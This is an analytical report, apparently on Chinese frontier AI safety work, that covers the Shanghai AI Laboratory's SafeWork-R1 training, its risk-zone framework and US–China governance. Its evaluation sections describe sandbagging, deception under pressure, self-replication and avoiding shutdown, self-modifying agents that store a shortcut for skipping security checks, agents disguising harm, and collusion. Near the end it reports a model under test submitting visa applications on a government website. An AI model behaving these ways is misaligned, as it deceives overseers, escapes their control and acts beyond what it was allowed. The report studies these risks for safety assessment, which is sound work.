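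The diagonal would have a definite meaning if capability meant the damage a model's failure could cause and safety meant how rarely the model fails. If a model could cause $1 million in damage and fails once in 100 uses, the expected loss is $10,000 per use. A successor that could cause $10 million in damage would have to fail only once in 1,000 uses to keep the expected loss the same. If each axis is marked in factors of ten, the successor is one step to the right and one step up, so the line between the two models is at exactly 45°. The law would then require that the expected loss per use never rise.

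That version would be testable, but only with many trials. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 representative trials with no failures, and showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. That version would also treat a small chance of an enormous disaster like a larger chance of a moderate one, which many people would reject.

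Yang and colleagues do not define a unit of safety. They allow "some flexibility" around the line without saying how much, and they leave testing their framework to future work. A critic could fairly call the law a slogan that suits an institution building powerful models, since it sets no upper limit on capability as long as safety keeps pace. The law also fits open-weight models badly. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model reduces its safety but not its capability, and the developer cannot undo the change.

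The law is still useful as a rule for setting priorities. A laboratory that takes it seriously has to measure safety throughout training and publish the results next to its capability scores. Few Chinese developers publish any safety results.

### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

SafeWork-R1 is the laboratory's attempt to put the law into practice. The team started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters that accepts text and images (*SafeWork-R1* technical report, 2025).

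The team first built three verifiers, which are smaller or similar-sized models that score answers:

- The safety verifier judges whether an answer is harmful, and also whether a refusal was unnecessary. The team trained it on 45,000 examples with images and 20,000 ordinary requests, among other data.
- The value verifier labels answers "good" or "bad" using 80,000 examples from more than 70 kinds of situation. When a request is malicious, a bare refusal does not count as good. The answer also has to steer the conversation towards something constructive.
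- The knowledge verifier penalises lucky guesses. It learned to prefer answers that are both correct and confident, and to mark down a correct answer that the model could not reproduce consistently.

Training then had four stages.

The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning by imitating worked examples, many of them produced by stronger models. The team filtered out examples that were wrong, repetitive or incoherent.

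**Reinforcement learning on several goals.** In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The size of each adjustment depends on how far an answer's score is above or below the average for that question. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the first two get +0.5 and the others −0.5. The algorithm also limits how much the model can change in one step.

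The team trained general ability first, and then safety, values and general ability together, because it had found that models tend to forget safety training when later trained on harder subjects. The reward combined four scores, for attention to the image, helpfulness, correct format and success at the particular task. To prepare the model for jailbreaks, the team reworded harmful requests using synonyms and different sentence structures.

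Reasoning models often write something harmful in their reasoning even when the final answer is safe, so the team rewarded shorter reasoning. On general questions, it sorted each set of answers by length and gave the shorter half a small bonus and the longer half a small penalty. If the longer answers had an average reward of 0.8, each shorter answer would gain 0.02, and a long answer with a reward of 1 would lose 0.025. The team reports that models trained this way also did better on safety and value tests.

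**Searching with a stated confidence.** Finally, the model learned to search the web, read what it found and say how sure it was. The team wanted a reliability of at least 0.9, meaning that the model's confidence should match whether it was right. After each training step, the software adjusted λ, the weight that reliability carried against accuracy:

new λ = old λ × exp(β × (0.9 − reliability))

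β sets the speed of adjustment. When reliability fell below 0.9, the weight grew, so training put more emphasis on honest confidence. In a seven-billion-parameter version, the share of answers that were wrong but certain fell from 50% to 2% on average over four search tests, while accuracy rose from 18% to 29%.

### What the gains measure

The table gives the percentage of safe or appropriate answers on four tests. The other models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table shows how SafeWork-R1 compared with other models when it came out.

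| Test | What it checks | Baseline (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | SafeWork-R1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests using text and images | 70.4 | 92.0 | Claude Opus 4, 82.1 |
| MSSBench | Whether the model notices that a picture makes a request risky | 53.8 | 74.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.5 |
| SIUO | Harmless text and images that together invite an unsafe answer | 38.2 | 90.5 | GPT-4.1, 92.9 |
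| XSTest | Harmless requests that the model should answer | 91.2 | 99.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100.0 |
| Average | | 63.4 | 89.2 | GPT-4.1, 84.1 |

The average rose by 25.8 percentage points, or 41% of the baseline. The advertised gain of 46.54% matches neither figure and is probably a relative gain over a slightly different set of tests. About half of the increase comes from SIUO. Without it, the average gain is about 17 points, which is still large. The rise on XSTest matters too, because it shows that the model did not earn its scores on the other tests by refusing almost everything.

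On a set of moral questions with images, SafeWork-R1 became better at judging and classifying behaviour, but its score for responding to moral situations fell from 75.7 to 70.9.

The laboratory measured resistance to jailbreaks with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training. By this measure, the share of harmless answers rose from 79% to 95% in single-turn attacks and from 61% to 90% in attacks spread over several turns, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 81%. A model trained this way may learn to give harmful answers that the verifier misses. The verifier is wrong on about one in seven cases in the laboratory's own test set. The team read some of the conversations, found harmful content in SafeWork-R1's answers that the verifier had not scored as very harmful, and acknowledged this as a limitation. An outside group should repeat the tests with a different verifier.

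The laboratory also has ties to MM-SafetyBench, one of the four public tests. Chao Yang, first author of the AI-45° Law paper, helped write the test.

The team's claim that the model has an "intrinsic safety mindset" needs more support. The team measured how closely the model's internal activity at each word matched a safe reference answer, and found sudden peaks, which it calls "safety aha moments", at words such as "avoid", "legal" and "remember". These peaks may show that the model has begun to reason about danger, but part of the match could come from shared vocabulary, because safe answers often contain such words.

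In one of the report's examples, a user uploads a picture of a snowboarder doing a stunt in a city and asks how to improve their balance. SafeWork-R1 gives advice and adds a warning to check that the place is safe and legal. This is sensible behaviour in a chatbot, but it has little bearing on whether a model would resist shutdown or hide its abilities from testers, the dangers that Yang and colleagues placed beyond the red lines. SafeWork-R1 shows that training can improve safety scores without reducing general ability, at least for conversation. It does not show whether the same holds for loss of control.

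### AgentDoG

The laboratory has built a separate classifier for agents. An agent can give a harmless final answer after leaking a customer's data, and a filter that checks only the answer will miss the leak. *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a small model that checks the full record of an agent's run for unsafe steps. The model can also identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow.

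The laboratory tested AgentDoG on ATBench, a set of 500 recorded runs, half of them unsafe, involving 1,575 tools. The best version classified 92.8% of the runs correctly, compared with 90.0% for GPT-5.2, a difference of 14 runs. On a later version of ATBench with 1,000 runs, the same classifier scored 64.0%. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports 72.4% for its standard successor of the same size and 73.7% for GPT-5.4. A small model that anyone can run cheaply is useful at that accuracy, but it still misjudged more than a quarter of the runs in its own developer's test.

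### Shanghai as host, investor and regulator

The laboratory benefits from a city government that wants Shanghai to be a centre of AI diplomacy. Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference every July. China's premier opened it in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech for the first time. The laboratory exhibits at the conference and also helps organise it. In 2025 it ran the plenary on scientific frontiers with the government of Shanghai's Xuhui district and an academic alliance. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among that year's more than 100 smaller forums, up from 15 in 2024.

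Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, met the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton before the 2025 conference and spoke of coordinating development with safety. Hinton and other scientists, including researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, then signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which warns that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. It calls for red lines that other countries can verify.

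On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy. China first proposed such an organisation at the 2025 conference. Alvin Wang Graylin describes it as an infrastructure and training initiative for developing countries (Graylin and colleagues). Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years.

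Graylin thinks China wants to use the new organisation to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the United Nations can agree on anything binding. But he also thinks the organisation's actual work could complement a proposed UN fund for AI, which has much the same aims. He recommends that other countries take part as observers or help with technical standards for evaluation. If the organisation takes up safety testing, the laboratory is well placed to supply the tests, since it is in the same city and already runs a large testing platform.

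In 2022 Shanghai's legislature passed regulations that promote the AI industry and grade AI products by risk. The city keeps a list of high-risk products and reviews whether they comply, while companies can release lower-risk products subject to disclosure beforehand and checks afterwards. The regulations apply only in Shanghai and cannot override national law.

City officials have reasons to favour growth because, according to Graylin, the central authorities judge regional leaders by jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability. Local governments offer start-ups office space and computing power, and increasingly want shares in return. A Shanghai state investment company, for instance, owns part of the model developer StepFun. A city that hosts, funds and partly owns its AI companies has a conflict of interest much like the laboratory's. An independent testing centre would help, but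 the safety institute that Shanghai set up in 2024 had produced no visible work by the end of that year.

### Other Shanghai institutions

Fudan University has published some of the most relevant research in the city. Its researchers tested agents in AutoControl Arena, their software for building test environments. Weaker agents caused harm mainly through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise harmful actions as legitimate behaviour, according to AI Safety in China. If that pattern holds, safety tests that look for obvious mistakes will become less useful as models improve.

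Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University led the work on R-Judge, a set of recorded agent runs that the laboratory used as a second test for AgentDoG. The laboratory can therefore measure its own work against outside work from the two universities. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute does basic research and is influential mainly through its head, Andrew Yao, who signed the Shanghai Consensus and helps convene the dialogues that produced it.

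Less public information is available about the city's two best-known model companies, StepFun and MiniMax. StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo's signature on the Shanghai Consensus was notable because most signatories were academics or policy experts, but it does not show how StepFun tests its models. MiniMax has completed the commerce ministry's registration for releasing technology abroad, but this does not involve a safety test. A foreign partner should ask both companies for test results on the model it wants to use, including results for versions without safeguards if the weights are public.

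### Security links and American restrictions

Zhou's role in WG9 brings him into contact with the security services through two of the group's vice-chairs, but this does not make the laboratory a security agency.

An organisation can only establish which American restrictions apply by checking the official lists on the day it acts. Three sets matter most. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which already includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, restricts exports. The Treasury's sanctions lists can prohibit payments and other dealings. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies mainly affects defence contracts, but many universities and companies treat a listing as a warning.

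A search should cover the Chinese and English names of the laboratory, university or company, and those of its subsidiaries and joint institutes, because a listing may name only one legal entity in a group. An organisation that does not appear may still do military research, since the lists contain only those the US government has chosen to name. Entries can also change for diplomatic reasons. In July 2026, the request Graylin heard most often from the Chinese side was to remove Chinese companies from such lists.

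## How the Shanghai AI Laboratory assesses frontier risks

The laboratory's tests of SafeWork-R1 mostly concern conversation. The laboratory uses a separate procedure, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or escape human control. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI. Version 1.0 came out in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later.

Two technical reports apply the procedure. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models and seven areas of risk. For a 2026 update of the same title, known as F1.5, Liu, Yu and colleagues revised the tests in five of those areas and ran them on newer models.

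### Six stages

The framework leads from a list of possible dangers to a decision about a particular model. Tse and colleagues, who adapted version 2.0 for open-weight models, describe six stages. The Hangzhou company with the unreleased hacking model could go through them as follows:

1. Identify the risks. The framework sorts them into misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. A thief who turns the model on a hospital would be misuse, while a model that attacks a real network during a test would be loss of control.
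2. Set thresholds. The company writes down which outcomes it considers unacceptable and which signs should serve as early warnings.
3. Analyse the risks. It looks for those signs before training, before deployment and while people use the model.
4. Evaluate the results. It compares them with the thresholds and places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Mitigate. It adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk, and repeats this until the risk is acceptable.
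6. Govern. Risk committees and review boards check that staff follow the procedure, and named people answer for the decisions.

The order of the second and third stages matters because a developer that sees the score first may be tempted to set the threshold just above it. The procedure also applies before a public launch, so it could cover the Hangzhou model while only the company's own engineers use it, but the company would have to adopt it voluntarily.

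### Environment, threat source and capability

The same test score can mean very different levels of danger, depending on who has the model and where it runs. Assessors therefore consider three things together, in what the framework calls E-T-C analysis:

- The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which the model works, including its users, the local regulations, the infrastructure it depends on and the available oversight.
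- The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. It may be a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself, if its goals differ from those its developer intended.
- The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do without added safeguards that makes the harm possible. Assessors pay most attention to bottlenecks, the abilities that decide whether the harm can happen at all.

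The Hangzhou model could get a modest grade under TC260's system because few people use it. An E-T-C analysis also covers who might cause harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the environment would be that service's own servers, where the company's rules don't apply. The bottleneck capability might be turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The small number of legitimate users would no longer be a reason to consider the model lower-risk.

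### Lines and zones

In the general framework, a red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to it. For example, an assessor might draw a red line at an AI-enabled attack that shuts down a region's electricity. The yellow line might be a model that can carry out every step of such an attack on a simulated network.

Testers can safely measure whether a model has reached a yellow line, but they cannot safely observe it crossing a red line. To conclude that it has crossed one, they have to infer from test results what would happen outside the test.

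| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable | Deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Early warning | Strengthen safeguards, require authorisation and control deployment |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk falls |

For a yellow-zone model that the developer hosts, the measures in version 2.0 include checking users' identities, filtering questions and answers, and overseeing where and how customers use the model.

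### The models and the first results

In 2025 the laboratory tested 13 open-weight models and five closed ones, all available by 10 July of that year. Eight came from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. The 2026 update covers 13 different models, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The laboratory's own InternLM models are on neither list.

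The laboratory first measured general ability with 12 benchmarks, because the AI-45° Law compares safety with capability. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require tools, scores ranged from 4.9% for the smallest Llama model to 61.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 50.3%, compared with 20.0% for V3, a standard model of the same size. The laboratory ran some of these tests with Inspect, open-source software from UK AISI, so a foreign institute could repeat them with familiar tools.

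| Area | What the 2025 tests measured | Zone in 2025 | What the 2026 update added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles and complete attacks | Green for all | More complex attack scenarios |
| Biology and chemistry | Laboratory troubleshooting, dangerous knowledge and refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most | Nothing |
| Persuasion | Changes in the opinions of people or other models | Yellow for most | Tests of newer models persuading other models |
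| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure and hiding abilities | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Dishonesty caused by small amounts of bad training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secret pursuit of a different goal | Green for all | Agents that change their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on another machine | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Scarce resources and threats of termination |
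| Collusion | Fraud by groups of agents | None given | Nothing |

No model crossed a red line in 2025, but the Shanghai AI Lab found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling among newly released models. The zones don't show this decline, because a model can become considerably more dangerous while staying in the green zone.

### Cyber offence

The laboratory distinguishes between a model that helps a human carry out a cyberattack and one that carries out the attack by itself. It tests for the first danger with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. In the test for the second, the model must analyse a weakness and develop a working attack without help.

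All 18 models stayed below the yellow line in 2025. Liu and colleagues report that in capture-the-flag challenges, the models quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that required long-term planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The models were poor at correcting their own mistakes, so they tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all.

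The update added 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, the laboratory's test of autonomous attacks, bringing the total to 32 environments. It also introduced a defensive method in which a red team attacks a system and a blue team repairs it over several rounds. Liu and colleagues report that this competition increased the share of weaknesses that the models fixed.

The green zone ratings from 2025 are not a reliable description of current models. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the strongest comparison models could often run code of their choice on the target, and a model with that ability needs a new assessment.

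### Biology and chemistry

In one of the three tests in this area, a model has to find errors in a laboratory protocol, the written instructions for an experiment. This is more revealing than a quiz about pathogens, because a beginner with correct instructions may still need help when an experiment fails. The other two tests measure the model's dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and how readily it refuses to share that knowledge.

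The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and called for more detailed threat modelling before anyone drew a firmer conclusion. This finding is more cautious than the one for cyber offence, where the laboratory stated that no model had crossed the yellow line, but a count of green and yellow results would not show that difference.

The update did not revisit biology and chemistry, so the laboratory's evidence is oldest in the area where it was least certain. Concordia AI's monitoring platform partly fills this gap. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that over about a year the highest risk index for any model rose by 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry, 31% in cyber offence and 50% in loss of control. Concordia AI reported much larger rises in 2026, after launching a new version of the platform.

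### Deception, self-improvement and escape

The first of two deception tests puts the model under pressure to contradict its own beliefs. The second looks for sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. Most models were in the green zone for deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. A yellow result also makes a model's other results less reliable, because a model that hides its abilities may be in the green zone for cyber offence only because it underperformed on the test.

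Liu and colleagues also studied how models can become dishonest by accident. When 1–5% of the training samples were flawed, models became dishonest in subjects unrelated to those samples. Reducing the share of flawed samples improved honesty only slightly. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on customer feedback could therefore unintentionally make the model less honest, and would need to test it again.

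In 2025 the laboratory assessed the area called uncontrolled AI research by testing whether a model appeared to follow its developers' goal while secretly pursuing another. All the models were in the green zone. The area's name is misleading, because the test did not measure whether models could do AI research on their own. A model with no hidden goal could still be good at AI research and speed up the recursive self-improvement that worries TC260.

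The update addressed the subject more directly by studying agents that change themselves. Such an agent may remember how it completed earlier tasks and build tools to reuse. If it discovers that skipping a security check earns better ratings from users, it may store that shortcut and repeat it in more dangerous settings. Liu and colleagues found that safety reminders and restrictions in the prompt gave only superficial protection against such changes. They also observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no clear sign that interaction made the agents less safe.

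To replicate itself, a model has to copy its weights, code and software environment to another machine and start a working copy there without supervision. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone in 2025. The 2026 version of the test adds scarce resources and repeated threats of termination, to see whether the model makes unnecessary copies or acts to avoid being shut down. Success shows what a model can do once it has access to its own weights, but a real escape would also depend on how well the developer protects them.

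The laboratory did not assign a risk zone to collusion, in which several agents work together to deceive people and steal money or sensitive information. This risk arises from the interaction between agents and the social system around them, so the laboratory did not think it could be judged from one model's capability. A regulator who approved agents one at a time would have the same difficulty judging it.

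### From a persuasion score to a zone

Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion in 2025 because they influenced people effectively. A hypothetical experiment shows how an assessor might reach that conclusion and how much it depends on judgement.

Suppose 200 people rate their agreement with a proposal to ban private cars from a city centre, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of them then talk to a model that tries to persuade them, and the other half talk to it about something else. Agreement rises by 12 points in the first group and 4 in the second, so the model's effect is 8 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the uncertainty is:

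standard error = 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 2.8 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 13.5 points. If the yellow line were at 5 points, the estimate would be above it, but the interval would include values below it. An assessor who wants to avoid missing a danger would choose yellow, while one who wants proof that the model has crossed the line would choose green. With 800 participants and the same averages, the interval would narrow to between 5.2 and 10.8, and both would choose yellow.

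One way to set the threshold, which a larger sample can't determine, is to compare the model with people. If a professional campaigner also moved opinions by 8 points, a single conversation with the model would add little danger, but the model can hold thousands of conversations at once. The topic also matters, since people probably change their minds more easily about an unfamiliar tax rule than about their religion.

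The assessor then has to consider the environment and the threat source. In a debating app, users know they are talking to a machine and expect it to argue. On a social network, a political group could run the same model behind hundreds of false identities. The score of 8 points might justify a green zone for the app and a yellow zone for the network. The assessor would need evidence about consequences, such as whether the opinions last and change how people vote, to justify a red zone.

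The 2026 update changed the test, which makes comparison with earlier results harder. Liu and colleagues measured how well ten newer models persuaded other models, and found that recent reasoning models were much better at it than earlier generations. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but models may accept arguments that people would reject, or reject arguments that people would accept.

Liu and colleagues also developed a training method that reduced opinion shifts by up to 62.36%. A reduction of that size would lower the imaginary score from 8 points to about 3 and move the model into the green zone. But the method appears to make models harder to persuade. That would help an agent resist a fraudster, though it might not make the agent any less persuasive to people.

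### How far the zones can be trusted

A test may understate a model's abilities if testers don't draw them out fully. The laboratory's own capability results suggest this happened. On a set of competitive programming problems, Alibaba's Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 34.5%, while the version with 32 billion scored 17.3%. The larger model's low score more likely reflects some detail of the setup, such as a limit on the length of its reasoning, than a real lack of ability.

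This problem is worse for open-weight models because an attacker can retrain them. A green result from testing the unmodified version is therefore weaker evidence for the 13 open-weight models than for the five closed ones.

Fixed questions are also an imperfect substitute for real tasks. A model that correctly answers questions about dangerous biology may be repeating a textbook, so high scores would not show that it can guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. Liu and colleagues accept that parts of the first assessment were too narrow, and say that the threats from deceptive alignment and agents such as OpenClaw had received too little attention.

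The laboratory helped set the thresholds, ran the assessment and assigned models to the zones. It left out its own models, so it could not favour them, but this also meant that InternLM was not publicly compared with its competitors. An outside group could reduce the risk of bias by setting the thresholds before the laboratory runs the tests, or by assigning the zones without knowing which model produced which scores.

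Progress between the two reports is also hard to track because no model appears in both and the update's summary table has no column for zones. The laboratory's web page for the update, AI45Lab's *Safety Report*, gives precise scores for refusals and jailbreaks, but the laboratory labels the benchmark data there as illustrative and uses four levels of severity instead of three zones. The technical report is the better source for actual results.

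The framework calls for a developer to suspend work on a red-zone model. Its most serious limit is that no Chinese law requires the developer to do so, and the laboratory can't stop the work itself. A company could accept the test result but dispute the threshold, or ignore both.

These faults are common elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), an American assessment of leading AI companies, found in December that more of them were testing for frontier risks. But its reviewers thought the tests were weak and covered a narrow range of risks, and that the external reviews were far from independent.

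The laboratory names the models it tests and applies the same tests to competitors from different countries. Companies usually publish results only for their own models, and CAICT hides the names of the models it tests. A researcher who doubts one of the laboratory's findings about an open-weight model can download the model and try to repeat the test. This makes the laboratory's reports useful for comparing models and deciding what to investigate next, though they can't certify that a model is safe.

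### Influence on standards and companies

Claims about the framework's influence abroad are hard to verify. A publication list on Tsinghua University's website credits the report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but doesn't name any of them.

The laboratory is close to the people who write China's AI standards. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), the acknowledgements in TC260's framework 2.0 include leading research laboratories alongside government-linked technical bodies. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, praised the framework on the CAC's website as a "major leap" because it aimed to keep technology under human control. Zhou also leads WG9, which gives the laboratory another opportunity to promote its methods.

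But the laboratory's access to TC260 does not mean that TC260 has adopted its framework. TC260 reportedly uses five grades instead of three zones, and none of its three dimensions corresponds to the threat source.

Setting thresholds in advance also has support outside the laboratory. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, recommends it in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The report also calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and for ways to roll back or shut down a system. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, and contributors came from companies including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax. The report shows that a wide group of Chinese experts finds the approach acceptable. It is weak evidence of the laboratory's influence,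 since developers and researchers abroad also use such thresholds.

The strongest evidence comes from Z.AI, a major Chinese developer whose staff helped adapt the six stages, the lines and the zones for open-weight models in November 2026. Z.AI has thus endorsed a procedure under which it should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in stages three months earlier, in August. Tse and colleagues cite that release as an example of good practice but do not assign the model to a zone. The release therefore shows that Z.AI was willing to delay publishing weights for safety reasons, but not that the framework caused the delay. Better evidence of the framework's effect would be for Z.AI to publish the thresholds, test results and zone for a future model, especially if the result led it to withhold the weights.

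## How Chinese and US practice compare

Chinese developers address severe risks mostly through voluntary measures, such as adopting the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework or signing an industry commitment. The same was largely true of American developers until 2026, when state laws began to make some of their commitments legally binding. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a Washington debate on 1 December between a Utah lawmaker, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate, none of whom was confident that Congress would pass such a law within a year.

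### What binds an American developer

The United States also uses instruments of varying legal force. A federal statute binds companies throughout the country. A state law applies only to companies that do business in that state, but the largest developers all do business in California. An executive order instructs federal agencies, so a company can decline to cooperate unless some other law gives the agency power over it. Agency guidance and agreements with the White House carry no penalties.

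California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does the most about frontier risks. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Because developers write their own frameworks, a company can lower its risk of being fined by keeping its promises vague.

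New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. California's SB 813 would instead have private organisations verify the safety of developers that volunteer.

Other states have pulled back on AI regulation. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports, but the White House called the bill "unfixable" and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stands unless a court or Congress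 overrides it.

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, now wants stricter state laws to survive. Her party won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. TC260 warns about the same development in its framework but does not propose either requirement.

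The White House has relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 after the July intrusion at Hugging Face and other incidents. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories met officials again on 3 December, and *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) lists the deadlines they set. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and board committees aim to review compliance by the same date.

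### CAISI and the secret test

CAISI cannot demand access to a company's model, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let its predecessor examine major models before and after release. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI.

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI lost two directors in 2026, one within days of being hired, and then stopped publishing its findings on models. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there.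 Some critics fear that politics will shape CAISI's results, while others expect that being close to the president will bring it more money.

CAISI still helps to develop tests. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions written in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests, whereas these questions could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use. China's standard for pre-release assessment does not require comparable questions.

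A separate federal procedure covers AI models' cyber abilities. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, directs national security agencies to build a classified test of these abilities. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the government may ask for access to it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these evaluations, but Wang (*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026) found no published text, metrics or start date. CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) found the same in September.

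The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the work, since they take no money from developers. The CAC similarly both writes the rules and reviews the models. But the Chinese pass marks are in a public standard that anyone can check for weaknesses, while nobody outside the US government can do the same for the American test. Secrecy is easier to justify for the American test, because published cyber tasks could help attackers and let developers train on the answers.

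### Function by function

The table compares the two countries on eight functions. For China, "binding" includes duties in ministry notices, even where the penalty comes from another law.

| Function | China | Legal status | United States | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Filing for services open to the mainland public | Binding | None needed; government may see some models early | Early access is voluntary |
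| Tests for severe risks | TC260 and laboratory frameworks; ethics review of human control | Frameworks voluntary, ethics review binding | Large developers explain how they assess catastrophic risks; CAISI tests by agreement | Explanation binding in California, CAISI's tests voluntary |
| Published company frameworks | Joint industry commitments | Voluntary | Large developers publish their own | Binding in California, and in New York from 2027 |
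| Incident reporting | Serious cybersecurity incidents, to the authorities | Binding | Critical safety incidents, to state authorities; all AI incidents, according to the White House | State duty binding; legal force of White House demand unclear |
| Outside audit | Expert second review of certain research projects | Binding | Auditors under the accord; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Accord voluntary, Illinois binding from 2028 |
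| Penalties | Loss of service; fines up to RMB 10 million | Binding | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Binding |
| Open weights | Registration of listed technology for export; licences proposed | Registration binding, licences pending | No licence to publish weights | No restriction |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | No protection specific to AI developers | General law only | Protection for certain safety staff | Binding in California |

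In China, the Hangzhou company with the unreleased hacking model needs no filing while the model stays in-house, and at most its own ethics committee reviews the project. If it were a large developer under SB 53, it would have to publish how it manages the risks of internal use. Neither country would require it to pass a test or stop using a model that proved too dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing before release has also become less reliable, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

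#### Incidents

The two governments also define an incident differently. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Officials processed none of them, and the model had not broken into any system. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House then told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. The White House called this "not optional" but did not specify a penalty.

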